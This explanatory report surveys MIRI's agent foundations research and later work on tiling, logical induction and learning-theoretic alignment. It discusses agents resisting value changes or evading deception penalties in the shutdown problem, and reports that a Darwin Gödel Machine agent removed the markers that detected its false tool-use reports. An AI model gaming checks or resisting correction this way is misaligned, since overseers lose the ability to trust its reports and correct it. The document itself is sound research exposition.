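# How research on the foundations of agency changed after MIRI's agent foundations programme

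## What was MIRI's agent foundations programme, and what followed it?

Agent foundations is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research that seeks a mathematical account of what it means for an agent to reason well, choose well, and keep its goals when it changes itself. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that made the subject its main work in 2013 and let its agent foundations team go in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of building an AI system that pursues the goals its makers intend, now called the alignment problem.

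### Some concepts, with a coin

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions to make some outcomes more likely than others. A person or program that watches coin flips and bets on them is an agent. Its policy is the rule that determines its action for every history of observations, such as "bet on heads after two heads in a row, otherwise sit out". Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. If a bet gains 3 utility on heads and loses 2 on tails, and heads has probability 0.6, its expected utility is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. Sitting out has an expected utility of 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility bets.

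Bayesian updating is the rule for changing probabilities in light of evidence. The agent multiplies its credence in each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the event, then rescales the credences so they add up to one. Suppose the coin comes from a bag holding one fair coin and one with heads on both sides, so each starts with a credence of 1/2. The first toss lands heads, which was certain for the two-headed coin and had a probability of 1/2 for the fair one. The products are 1/2 and 1/4, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. A second head raises the credence in the two-headed coin to 4/5. A single tail would have reduced it to zero permanently.

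Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), measures how much two variables reveal about each other. If a friend reports the toss of a fair coin and gets it wrong one time in ten, the report gives about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Two tosses of the coin from the bag share about 0.07 bits, because a head on the first makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed, and so that the second will be a head. Once we know which coin it is, the tosses share no information. Much of the later work on abstraction is about variables that, like the coin's identity here, account for the information other variables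 share.

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed, and the activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. For example, a unit with weights 3 and −1 has an activation of 5 on the input (2, 1) and 1 on the input (1, 2).

### AIXI, the agent outside its world

MIRI's researchers took their picture of an ideal agent from Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter. In a problem that Solomonoff posed in 1964, a predictor sees one bit from its environment at each turn and must forecast the bits to come. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) credit him with answering which worlds are possible (all those that a computer program could generate), how likely each is (simpler worlds are more likely), and how to score the predictor (by its forecasts of its next observation).

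Hutter (2000) added actions and rewards. His agent, AIXI, sends out an action a at each turn and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It considers every program q that could be its environment and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of the program's length ℓ(q). Programs that disagree with the percepts so far drop out, which is Bayesian updating in its bluntest form. At turn k, with m the last turn, AIXI then picks its action as follows:

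```
w(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs e₁…eₘ when fed a₁…aₘ

next action = argmax[aₖ] Σ[eₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ]  (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)
```

The second line, read from the right, takes the total reward of one complete future and weights it by the programs that would produce that future. It then works backwards turn by turn, summing over the percepts, which the agent cannot control, and choosing the best action. No computer can carry this out, because no general procedure can determine what every program will output. It is still a complete two-line definition of what a perfect learner and planner would do in an arbitrary world.

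AIXI's defect, for MIRI's purposes, is that its own computation happens nowhere in the worlds it considers. It can predict that its actions will stop having any effect, but not that it will stop choosing them. A robot built this way would not recognize that a saw could damage its own processor. AIXI must also be larger than its world, since it contains a model of every candidate world. MIRI's *Embedded Agents* (2018) calls AIXI "dualistic", along with Alexei, an imagined video game player who sits outside the game. It contrasts them with Emmy, who is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same parts.

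The most obvious fix would be to let AIXI predict its own actions with the same universal rule it applies to its percepts. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people had mostly assumed that this fails, without proving it or analysing it in detail. The gap stayed open for a long time, which suggests that few people have worked on the question.

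### The agenda of 2014

MIRI published its research agenda on December 23, 2014, with six supporting papers, one for each problem area. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, both on MIRI's staff, wrote the agenda around three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

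Soares and Fallenstein thought testing was insufficient. They cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillator circuit, turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Simulating the circuit alone would not have predicted that solution. For a system smarter than its makers, they therefore wanted an exact statement of the problem it should solve and an explanation of why that system would solve it. Researchers could start work on the problem statement immediately, but the explanation had to wait until such systems existed.

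Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. Shannon's 1950 paper described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and backtracks. Nobody could run such a search, but trees and backtracking gave programmers terms in which to justify the shortcuts they did use. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields practice had come before theory, and claimed only that where mistakes kill people, certain theoretical insights had to come first.

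They also chose problems that others had neglected. They left out program verification, though they thought it important, because an active community already worked on it. They preferred problems that people could not safely hand over to AI systems later. They reasoned that an untrustworthy system might still do good work on computer vision, but that nobody should ask it how to make systems trustworthy.

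Six topics resulted, the first four of them under the heading of highly reliable agent design.

The first topic was realistic world-models. Solomonoff's three answers fail for an agent that runs inside its environment, because the only possible worlds are then those that contain the agent. That leaves open which worlds contain a given algorithm and what counts as a simple one among them. Soares and Fallenstein named this problem naturalised induction. They paired it with a second problem, ontology identification. An agent rewarded for what it sees has a reason to seize control of its own sensors, so it would be better to score the state of the world, say by the amount of diamond in it. But the goal defines diamond by an arrangement of atoms, while the agent's model of the world may be a large program that simulates quantum physics without representing atoms explicitly. Ontology identification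 is the problem of finding the diamond in such a model.

Decision theory, the second topic, asks which available action is best. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would have happened" had it taken another. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, the two must make the same move, but ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection. A correct method would trace the consequences of the agent's choice through every computation logically tied to it. That requires an account of logical counterfactuals, which would explain what follows if a fixed computation gives an output that it does not in fact give.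 Soares and Fallenstein had no such account, and pointed out that the intuition becomes less clear when the copy runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or agrees with the agent only 98% of the time.

The third problem was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory can represent doubt about which machine is inside a box, but not the doubt of someone who knows exactly how the machine is built and still can't work out where a ball dropped into it will come out. The theory assumes that reasoners know all the logical consequences of what they believe, and real reasoners nearly always fall short of this. The agenda called for a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable starting distribution over such statements, but Sawin and Demski had already proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can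 approximate it.

The fourth topic, Vingean reflection, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict the behaviour of a mind greater than one's own. An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be smarter. The agent has to approve the design on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does, the agent's reasoning is sound, and therefore the successor's reasoning is sound. In formal logic this argument leads to inconsistency, because of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results. MIRI's researchers also called the problem tiling, since each agent must be able to build another like itself.

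The fifth, error tolerance, concerns agents that let people correct them. An agent that values some outcome has a reason to resist any change to its values, and penalising it for deceiving its programmers only gives it a reason to find behaviour that falls outside the definition of deceit. The researchers worked on a simplified version called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press.

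The last topic was value specification. Soares and Fallenstein thought it was too hard to write down what "beneficial" means, and proposed studying agents that learn what to value.

### Two meanings of the name

MIRI's first technical agenda was originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI added the phrase "agent foundations" when it renamed the document for reprinting in July 2016, according to a later note in its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). It needed to distinguish the document from a second agenda it had just written, on advanced systems that learn from data. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) said researchers would spend about half their time on each agenda. The same announcement promised news of a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty, which turned out to be logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

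In the narrow sense, agent foundations means the problems on the 2014 list. People at MIRI used the term in roughly this sense, and counted the 2018 restatement as part of it. In the broad sense, it means any research that seeks a mathematical understanding of agents, whoever does it and with whatever tools. Much of the disagreement about whether the programme died or spread comes from people using the term in different senses.

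### The restatement as embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, recast the agenda around the contrast between Alexei, an agent outside his environment, and Emmy, an agent who is part of hers. Demski and Garrabrant described it as an informal survey of obstacles, and it proves no theorems. It first appeared in instalments, partly as a hand-drawn comic, and they expanded it in August 2020.

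Four facts about an embedded agent organise the survey. It has no well-defined channels for input and output, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it consists of parts like those of its surroundings. The facts overlap. An agent can improve itself only because it has parts, for example, and a world much bigger than the agent may contain copies of it, which muddles the question of where its outputs go. Demski and Garrabrant nonetheless drew one problem from each:

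- Decision theory: how to choose when the world is not a function that takes the agent's action as its input. They discuss counterfactuals about actions and about observations.
- Embedded world-models: how to reason with a model that has to fit inside the thing it describes. Most learning theory assumes that the true world is among the hypotheses, a condition called realizability, and a small agent in a big world cannot count on that.
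- Robust delegation: how an agent can hand its goals to something more capable than itself.
- Subsystem alignment: how to keep the parts of an agent from working at cross purposes, as when a search process that the agent runs for one task begins to pursue an aim of its own.

Most of the 2014 topics continued under the new headings, and subsystem alignment was the main addition. Naturalised induction and logical uncertainty became part of embedded world-models. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) treats three cases as forms of a single principal-agent problem: a person who builds an AI system, an agent that must trust its future selves, and an AI system that builds a successor more intelligent than itself. Under this framing, Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning, which were separate items in 2014, are closely related.

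The survey mainly changed the tone. The 2014 agenda sets out technical problems, each with a reference to follow up. Demski and Garrabrant first wanted a consistent way of thinking about Emmy, their example of an agent that is part of its environment, and they took AIXI as their standard of clarity.

### How it ended

By the time *Embedded Agency* came out, agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main work. In 2017 the institute had begun to put most of its effort into new, more engineering-heavy research directions. Soares, by then its executive director, described the change in a public update in November 2018. He said that MIRI would keep most results of the new work private by default, and he used the term "deconfusion" for the kind of understanding it was seeking. The agent foundations team continued alongside the new work.

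In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was referring to the engineering-heavy programme, though readers have sometimes taken his words as a verdict on agent foundations. Agent foundations did not benefit from the other programme's collapse. Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and gave the agent foundations team what it described as smaller-scale support. The team stayed the same size, and nobody tried to enlarge it.

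MIRI announced a new strategy in January 2024. The new chief executive wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that the institute would pursue policy, communications and research, with research probably the lowest priority. The reception of recent language models had persuaded the leadership that governments might listen. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a note to the announcement. She thought MIRI's longer-run advantage was in research, and mentioned that it could draw on its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulators.

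The team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained in its newsletter that AI capabilities had advanced quickly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that this type of work would give significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group within MIRI's legal and financial structure, with its own restricted funds, but decided against both.

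The stated reason was that the research would not pay off soon enough. MIRI did not say that the problems were the wrong ones or that anyone had shown them to be insoluble, and the same newsletter praised the team's work warmly. But MIRI's judgement about timing also depends on how fast the research had been going, so the episode bears on the merits of the method too.

### Who carried on

No organisation took over the programme. Supporters of the departing researchers set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied for money on behalf of several of them. It received rather little, and the researchers kept applying for grants individually. Meanwhile, other groups, some of which predated the break-up, were using different mathematics to study agents and learning systems. Each date below marks a published agenda, a founding or a departure, whichever best shows when the work began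 in its present form.

| Group | What it studies | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues | Agents as learners, with guarantees on how well they learn | 2018 |
| John Wentworth and David Lorell | Natural abstractions: which concepts different minds should come to share | About 2021 |
| Timaeus | How structure forms in neural networks during training | 2023 |
| Simplex | The geometry of a trained network's activations | 2024 |
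| Abram Demski | Tiling and other agent foundations problems | Independent since mid-2024 |
| AFFINE | Support for former members of the MIRI team | After June 2024 |
| Dovetail (Alex Altair) | Formal definitions of agents and of the problems they pose | Name in use from about the start of 2025 |
| Iliad, and the Carnegie Mellon conferences | Meetings on the mathematics of agency and alignment | Third Carnegie Mellon conference in March 2026 |

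Of these, only Demski and AFFINE come directly from MIRI's team. Timaeus studies how neural networks develop during training, and Simplex studies the activations of trained networks. None of the six topics of 2014 required the study of neural networks, and whether the two groups' work counts as agent foundations depends on how loosely one interprets the broad sense of the term.

Recent conferences have mixed topics from MIRI's programme with newer ones. The call for applications to *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, listed updateless decision theory and embedded agency alongside natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of learning under deep uncertainty. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for the following year's conference, on March 2–6, 2026. It had about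 35 places, which suggests the scale of the field. Their shorter list of topics included decision theory and logical induction, which come from MIRI's programme, as well as learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, and bounded optimality.

A better one comes from the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual survey of the field by the consultancy Arb Research. The review sorts papers and blog posts from the twelve months to November 30, 2025 into research agendas. The table lists the agendas closest to this report's subject, with guesses at full-time staff from the Shallow Review spreadsheet.

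| Agenda, as the review labels it | Papers and posts | Full-time staff (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 |
| High-actuation spaces | 7 | 1–10 |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 14 | 10–50 |
| Representation structure and geometry | 13 | 10–50 |

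High-actuation spaces is a project that uses category theory, the general mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to describe a system's goals independently of the hardware it runs on. The compilers put Timaeus and Simplex in the last two rows, but those rows also include the work of many people with no connection to either group, so the counts overstate what the two groups did.

The figures are rough in other ways. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say that they are not specialists in most of them. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology* page, they collected links by software, used a language model to filter them for relevance, and then checked the rest by hand, keeping about 700 of more than 2,000. They used only public material and admit that they mostly captured work that is already easy to write a paper about, which is a serious limitation for a subject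 whose practitioners spend years on ideas before publishing. They warn that being left out is not strong evidence against anyone. The same person can also appear under several agendas. Demski is under both agent foundations and tiling, and Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, is under both agent foundations and natural abstractions. AE Studio, a company with an entry elsewhere in the review, complained after publication that the entry gave its papers the wrong titles and cited a critique that does not exist.

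A difference of four papers between two agendas is therefore not meaningful, though the counts are probably the right order of magnitude. The first four headings in the table, which cover Demski's, Wentworth's and Kosoy's work, total 30 items for the year. Sparse coding, a single technique for breaking a network's activations into interpretable components, had 44.

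## Why did agents that prove their successors safe give way to agents that learn?

Tiling agents had the fewest papers and posts of any row in that table, though it was one of the first problems MIRI's researchers worked on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff refined their ideas about it at two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013. They then released *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a draft of about 20,000 words on agents that approve successors much like themselves without being able to foresee exactly what those successors will do.

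Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, illustrates this kind of approval with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched the game tree. An agent has to judge its successor in the same way. It may reason about every action the successor might take, but it may not assume that it knows which one the successor will choose.

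### The Löbian obstacle

The most straightforward design is an agent that acts only on proofs. Fix a formal system T, strong enough to do arithmetic, and let the agent take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Now suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It has to reason as follows:

1. The successor will do X only if T proves that X is safe.
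2. If T proves that X is safe, then X is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The first step follows from the successor's design. The agent must prove the second step inside T, for every X, and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why this is a problem. □P means "there is a proof of P in T".

```
Löb's theorem: if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.
```

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "not P" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system proves that T has no proof of P, and therefore that adding "not P" to T creates no contradiction. This means it proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not P" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

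Now let P be "X is safe". If T proves step 2 for every X, then by Löb's theorem T proves that every X is safe, including blowing up the laboratory. T presumably also proves that blowing up the laboratory is not safe, and from this contradiction it can prove any statement. If an agent fully trusts its own proofs, they therefore don't show that any action is safe.

An agent can still trust a system weaker than its own. Let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves P, then P", let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the statements added to each system are only about the one below it. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, but an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor that uses any of these systems. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only delays this. Each successor can also prove less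 than its predecessor, since an agent that uses T₅ can prove that T₄ is consistent but an agent that uses T₄ cannot. The agents therefore become weaker reasoners with each change that was supposed to improve them.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. They also had no satisfactory criterion for agents that reason with probabilities.

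### Proving that there will be a proof

One repair stays within logic. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, uses a toy problem in which a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every program in every chain of successors that starts from it. In words, his two designs are:

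The first bot takes the chocolate, and it accepts a successor Y if T proves that every bot in every chain of successors from Y takes the chocolate.

Second bot:  takes the chocolate; accepts Y if T proves certified(Y).
  certified(Y):  Y takes the chocolate, and for every Z that Y accepts,
                 T proves certified(Z).
```

To accept a copy of itself, the first bot must prove that every Y it accepts is good, which means proving □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y. If Y is a bot that refuses chocolate, good(Y) is false, so the first bot would have to prove that T never proves good(Y). Löb's theorem rules that out. The second bot only has to prove that every Z it accepts comes with a proof of certified(Z), which is trivial because it accepts nothing else.

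The second bot gets this result by relying on a weaker guarantee. It can establish that each successor will come with a proof, but it can conclude that the successors will take the chocolate only if it assumes that T's proofs are true. Payor says that somebody had proposed the idea 13 years earlier and that the trick is brittle. For example, the second bot rejects a bot that looks for a proof that a proof exists, though that bot would do no harm if T is sound. One reader objected that the self-referential definition of "certified" might have many solutions, so that bots using different ones would distrust each other, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

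Löb's theorem can even produce self-trust directly, though only under fragile conditions. In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, each agent in a chain can continue, quit or explode. If every agent considers continuing first, Löb's theorem yields a proof that they all continue, but the self-trust fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it has correctly worked out what continuing would lead to. This dependence on the order in which agents consider their options makes it hard to build a safe system on the result.

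### A market in place of a proof

Another way out is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. That first required a definition of good probabilities for mathematical statements, which was the logical uncertainty problem in the 2014 agenda. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues answered it in *Logical Induction* (2016).

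"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner names a price between 0 and 1 for each of a growing list of mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A slow but reliable process proves theorems one after another. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices, and each trader is a program whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

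Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "this far-off digit of π is a 7" at 0.2. If 7s turn up one time in ten, a trader who sells shares in these statements profits on average, and can keep doing so while the price is too high. A trader exploits the market if, given what has been proved so far, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The logical induction criterion requires that no such trader exploits the market, so the price must approach 0.1, even if the reasoner cannot compute the digits when it sets the price.

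Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It runs through all the traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into a single trader. It then chooses prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

The reasoner's trust in its future self follows from the criterion. Let Pₙ(φ) be the price of a statement φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly, the theorem is:

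```
Pₙ( φ | Pₘ(φ) > p )  ≳  p

≳ means "at least, up to an error that goes to zero as n grows"
```

If all the reasoner learns is that it will later give φ a probability above 90%, it should now give φ about 90% or more. Otherwise a trader could profit from the difference between its current and later prices. The theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because of sentences such as "my price for this sentence on day m will be at most one half". If the reasoner learned that the price would be higher, it would know the sentence was false, yet a sharp threshold would require it to give the sentence a probability of about one half or more. Prices for such sentences settle very close to one half, and the blur prevents this conflict. Löb's theorem prevented the proof-based agent from having this kind of trust in its later conclusions, but the reasoner can have it because the trust is only approximate.

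The guarantee applies only in the limit, with no date by which the error will be small. Payor points out, in reply to a reader, that it ensures only that adversarially bad beliefs do finite damage over infinite time. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only beliefs, and an agent that trusts its later beliefs might still have a reason to alter its later choices. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for a decision theory based on logical induction, and hopes to improve on it significantly.

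### Regret, traps and an adviser

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy published *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, which treats the whole agent as a learner and judges its performance, usually by measuring regret.

```
regret(N) = expected reward of the best policy for this environment over N turns
            − expected reward of the agent's policy over the same N turns

regret bound:  regret(N) ≤ f(N)  for every environment in a given class
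```

The bound is useful if f(N) grows more slowly than N, because then the average loss per turn goes to zero. Suppose a gambler has 10,000 plays on two slot machines and doesn't know which is better. One pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. If she plays each machine 200 times and then sticks with the one that paid more, the 200 plays on the worse machine cost her 40 on average. By a standard inequality, her chance of then picking the wrong machine is below 0.04%, which adds less than 1 to her average loss. Her regret is therefore at most about 41, while the best policy would earn 6,000 on average. She hasn't proved anything about the machines, and she would do equally well if they were swapped.

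This works because she can recover from her mistakes. Suppose instead that a device has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 at every press and one that destroys the device, and nothing indicates which is which. Any learning rule has at least an even chance of getting nothing in one of the two possible worlds, so its regret there is at least N/2. Learning theorists call such an irreversible mistake a trap. Most regret bounds apply only when there are no traps or when the learner starts again after each episode.

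Kosoy's agenda treats self-modification as an action like any other, with consequences, some of which the agent may be unable to undo. An agent that deletes one of its own goals is like a learner that pressed the wrong button. The agent therefore needs a way to avoid traps it hasn't yet learned to recognise, rather than a theorem about what its successor can prove. Demski and colleagues raise the same difficulty, arguing that an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself is good because at any finite time it won't have seen all the consequences.

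Kosoy's answer is to give the agent an adviser, such as a human operator. In her *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent can hand any decision to the adviser and watch what the adviser does. She assumes that the adviser never falls into a trap and has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action. In the example, the agent sees the adviser press the blue button, learns that blue is safe, and can then press it itself. Kosoy proved a regret bound that holds even when there are traps, and the agent delegates only occasionally. Her proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and an agent with finitely many hypotheses, one of which must be true. Infra-Bayesianism, her later theory with Alexander Appel, relaxes the requirement that one of the hypotheses be true.

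The argument depends heavily on its assumption about the adviser. If the action is a rewrite of the agent's own program, the adviser has to avoid ruinous rewrites of a program that perhaps nobody fully understands. An adviser could do this by never changing the program, but if a rewrite is the best action, that adviser no longer meets the second condition.

### What a weaker guarantee buys

A proof of safety covers every action, but only in a world whose relevant facts somebody has already written down as axioms. A regret bound allows for a learner that starts out ignorant and makes mistakes, but it limits only an average. The gambler above had a regret of about 41. A gambler who played perfectly, except for a 1 in 150 chance of losing everything at the outset, would have a regret of 40, which is nearly the same, though only the second gambler is in danger of ruin. Anyone who cares about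 catastrophes has to give them a very large loss in the reward or bound their probability separately.

A reader of Payor's post suggested that each generation in a chain of successors could accept a small chance of failure, provided the chances shrink fast enough. If the first generation has a 0.5% chance of failing and the chance halves with each generation, an infinite chain has a less than 1% chance of ever failing. If the chance stays at 0.1%, only about 37% of chains survive a thousand generations. Payor replied that the difficulty is in the probabilities themselves, because the agent needs some reason to trust the ones it assigns to safety in particular. He expects that whatever works with probabilities can also be made to work in logic, once researchers find some missing pieces.

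### Recent work on trust

On Demski and colleagues' definition, which does not mention proof, one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. Their agents maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

Their first theorem, which is easy to prove, says that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy at once and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. This is because an unmodified policy can always produce the same behaviour. The three researchers found this unsatisfying because a single calculation determines all of the agent's behaviour, so there is no later self to trust.

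A more interesting theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows about its other choices only that they will follow the same rule. Suppose it could rewrite itself to force a particular action in another situation. The agent expects its rule to do at least as well there as any action it could force, so it has no reason to interfere. The proof assumes that a rewrite changes the agent's response to only one situation and doesn't set off further rewrites. It also assumes that the agent values its future choice as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They admit that this assumption comes close to violating the rule that an agent can't foresee its successor, and they call their results sketches.

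An unsigned and undated manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken that last assumption by using regret. Its agent starts with wrong estimates and learns, and any advantage it sees in modifying itself is at most the sum of several errors that each average out to zero over time. The proofs have not been checked, but if they are correct, they connect the tiling problem to the learning-theoretic approach.

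Demski has since moved closer to ordinary learning. In *Communication & Trust*, a follow-up from 2025, he dropped the special class of self-modifying actions with known effects. According to his *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), every action now has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In *Abram Demski*, his mentor entry for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he writes that he has put less weight on perfecting decision theory. He now models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. He thinks absolute safety can't be proved without assumptions, and wants to keep track of the assumptions each argument needs.

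Self-trust can also fail without any paradox. Vazquez Nuñez (2026), in *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, models an agent as a series of momentary selves with the same goal, each of which chooses the best action given what it believes its successors will do. As an invented example, let each self choose an action worth 0, 1 or 2, and let rewards count for 10% less with each step into the future. Suppose every self plays 1 and correctly believes that its successors would respond to any deviation by playing 0 for ever. Playing 1 is worth 10 and deviating is worth at most 2, so nobody deviates, although always playing 2 would be worth 20.

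The threat in the example is weak, because if one self did play 2, the next would gain nothing by playing 0 to punish it. Vazquez Nuñez discusses this problem and conjectures that a shared identity could let the selves trust each other without calculating what each will do. The conjecture does not yet have a precise statement or a proof.

### Tests in place of proofs

Engineers who build self-modifying programs have made a similar move away from proof. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, drops this requirement. It keeps an archive of coding agents, has one of them propose a change to its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Its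 score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

Löb's theorem is not an obstacle to testing, because a test makes no claim about every future action. But a test measures only what its designers thought to measure, and agents can end up optimising for the test itself. When Zhang and her colleagues set the system to reduce agents' false reports of having used a tool, one agent removed the markers used to detect those reports.

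## What does the learning-theoretic agenda put in place of logic?

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gives up theorems altogether, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda still uses them. Its theorems are about how well an agent does in a world it has to learn about, rather than what an agent can prove about its successors.

Kosoy kept most of MIRI's questions. Her agents still have to fit inside a world bigger than themselves, choose well when others can predict their choices, and work out where in the physical universe they are. Her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, outlines a hypothetical alignment method called Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn a user's values reliably and act on them, the problem called value specification on the 2014 list.

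The argument for using learning theory here is that regret bounds apply to an agent that starts out ignorant and, unlike a logical inductor's guarantee, hold for a definite number of turns. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo adds that anyone can discuss philosophical questions about what it means to have goals, but that these questions are too imprecise to settle.

### When the true world is not on the list

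Bayesian updating has strong guarantees only if one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads nine times in ten and that it lands tails nine times in ten, and gives each a credence of 1/2. In fact the coin follows a simple pattern, alternating between heads and tails and starting with heads. After the first head, the agent's credence in the heads-heavy coin is 0.9, and it assigns a probability of 0.82 to heads on the next toss. The toss lands tails, both credences return to 1/2, and the cycle starts again. If the agent bets at even odds whenever it thinks one side is more likely, it will lose on every second toss forever.

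Adding the alternating coin to the list would fix this case but not the general problem. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is far more complex than the agent. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, presents infra-Bayesianism as a response to this problem.

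Kosoy and Appel's solution is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion. Physics limits how fast the car can accelerate, but the driver may do anything within those limits. A learner can know the limits without a theory of the driver. For the alternating coin, a partial hypothesis might be that every even-numbered toss lands tails and the others may land either way. An agent that learned this would bet on tails at every even-numbered toss and not bet on the others, so it would win every bet it made.

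### Credal sets and the worst case

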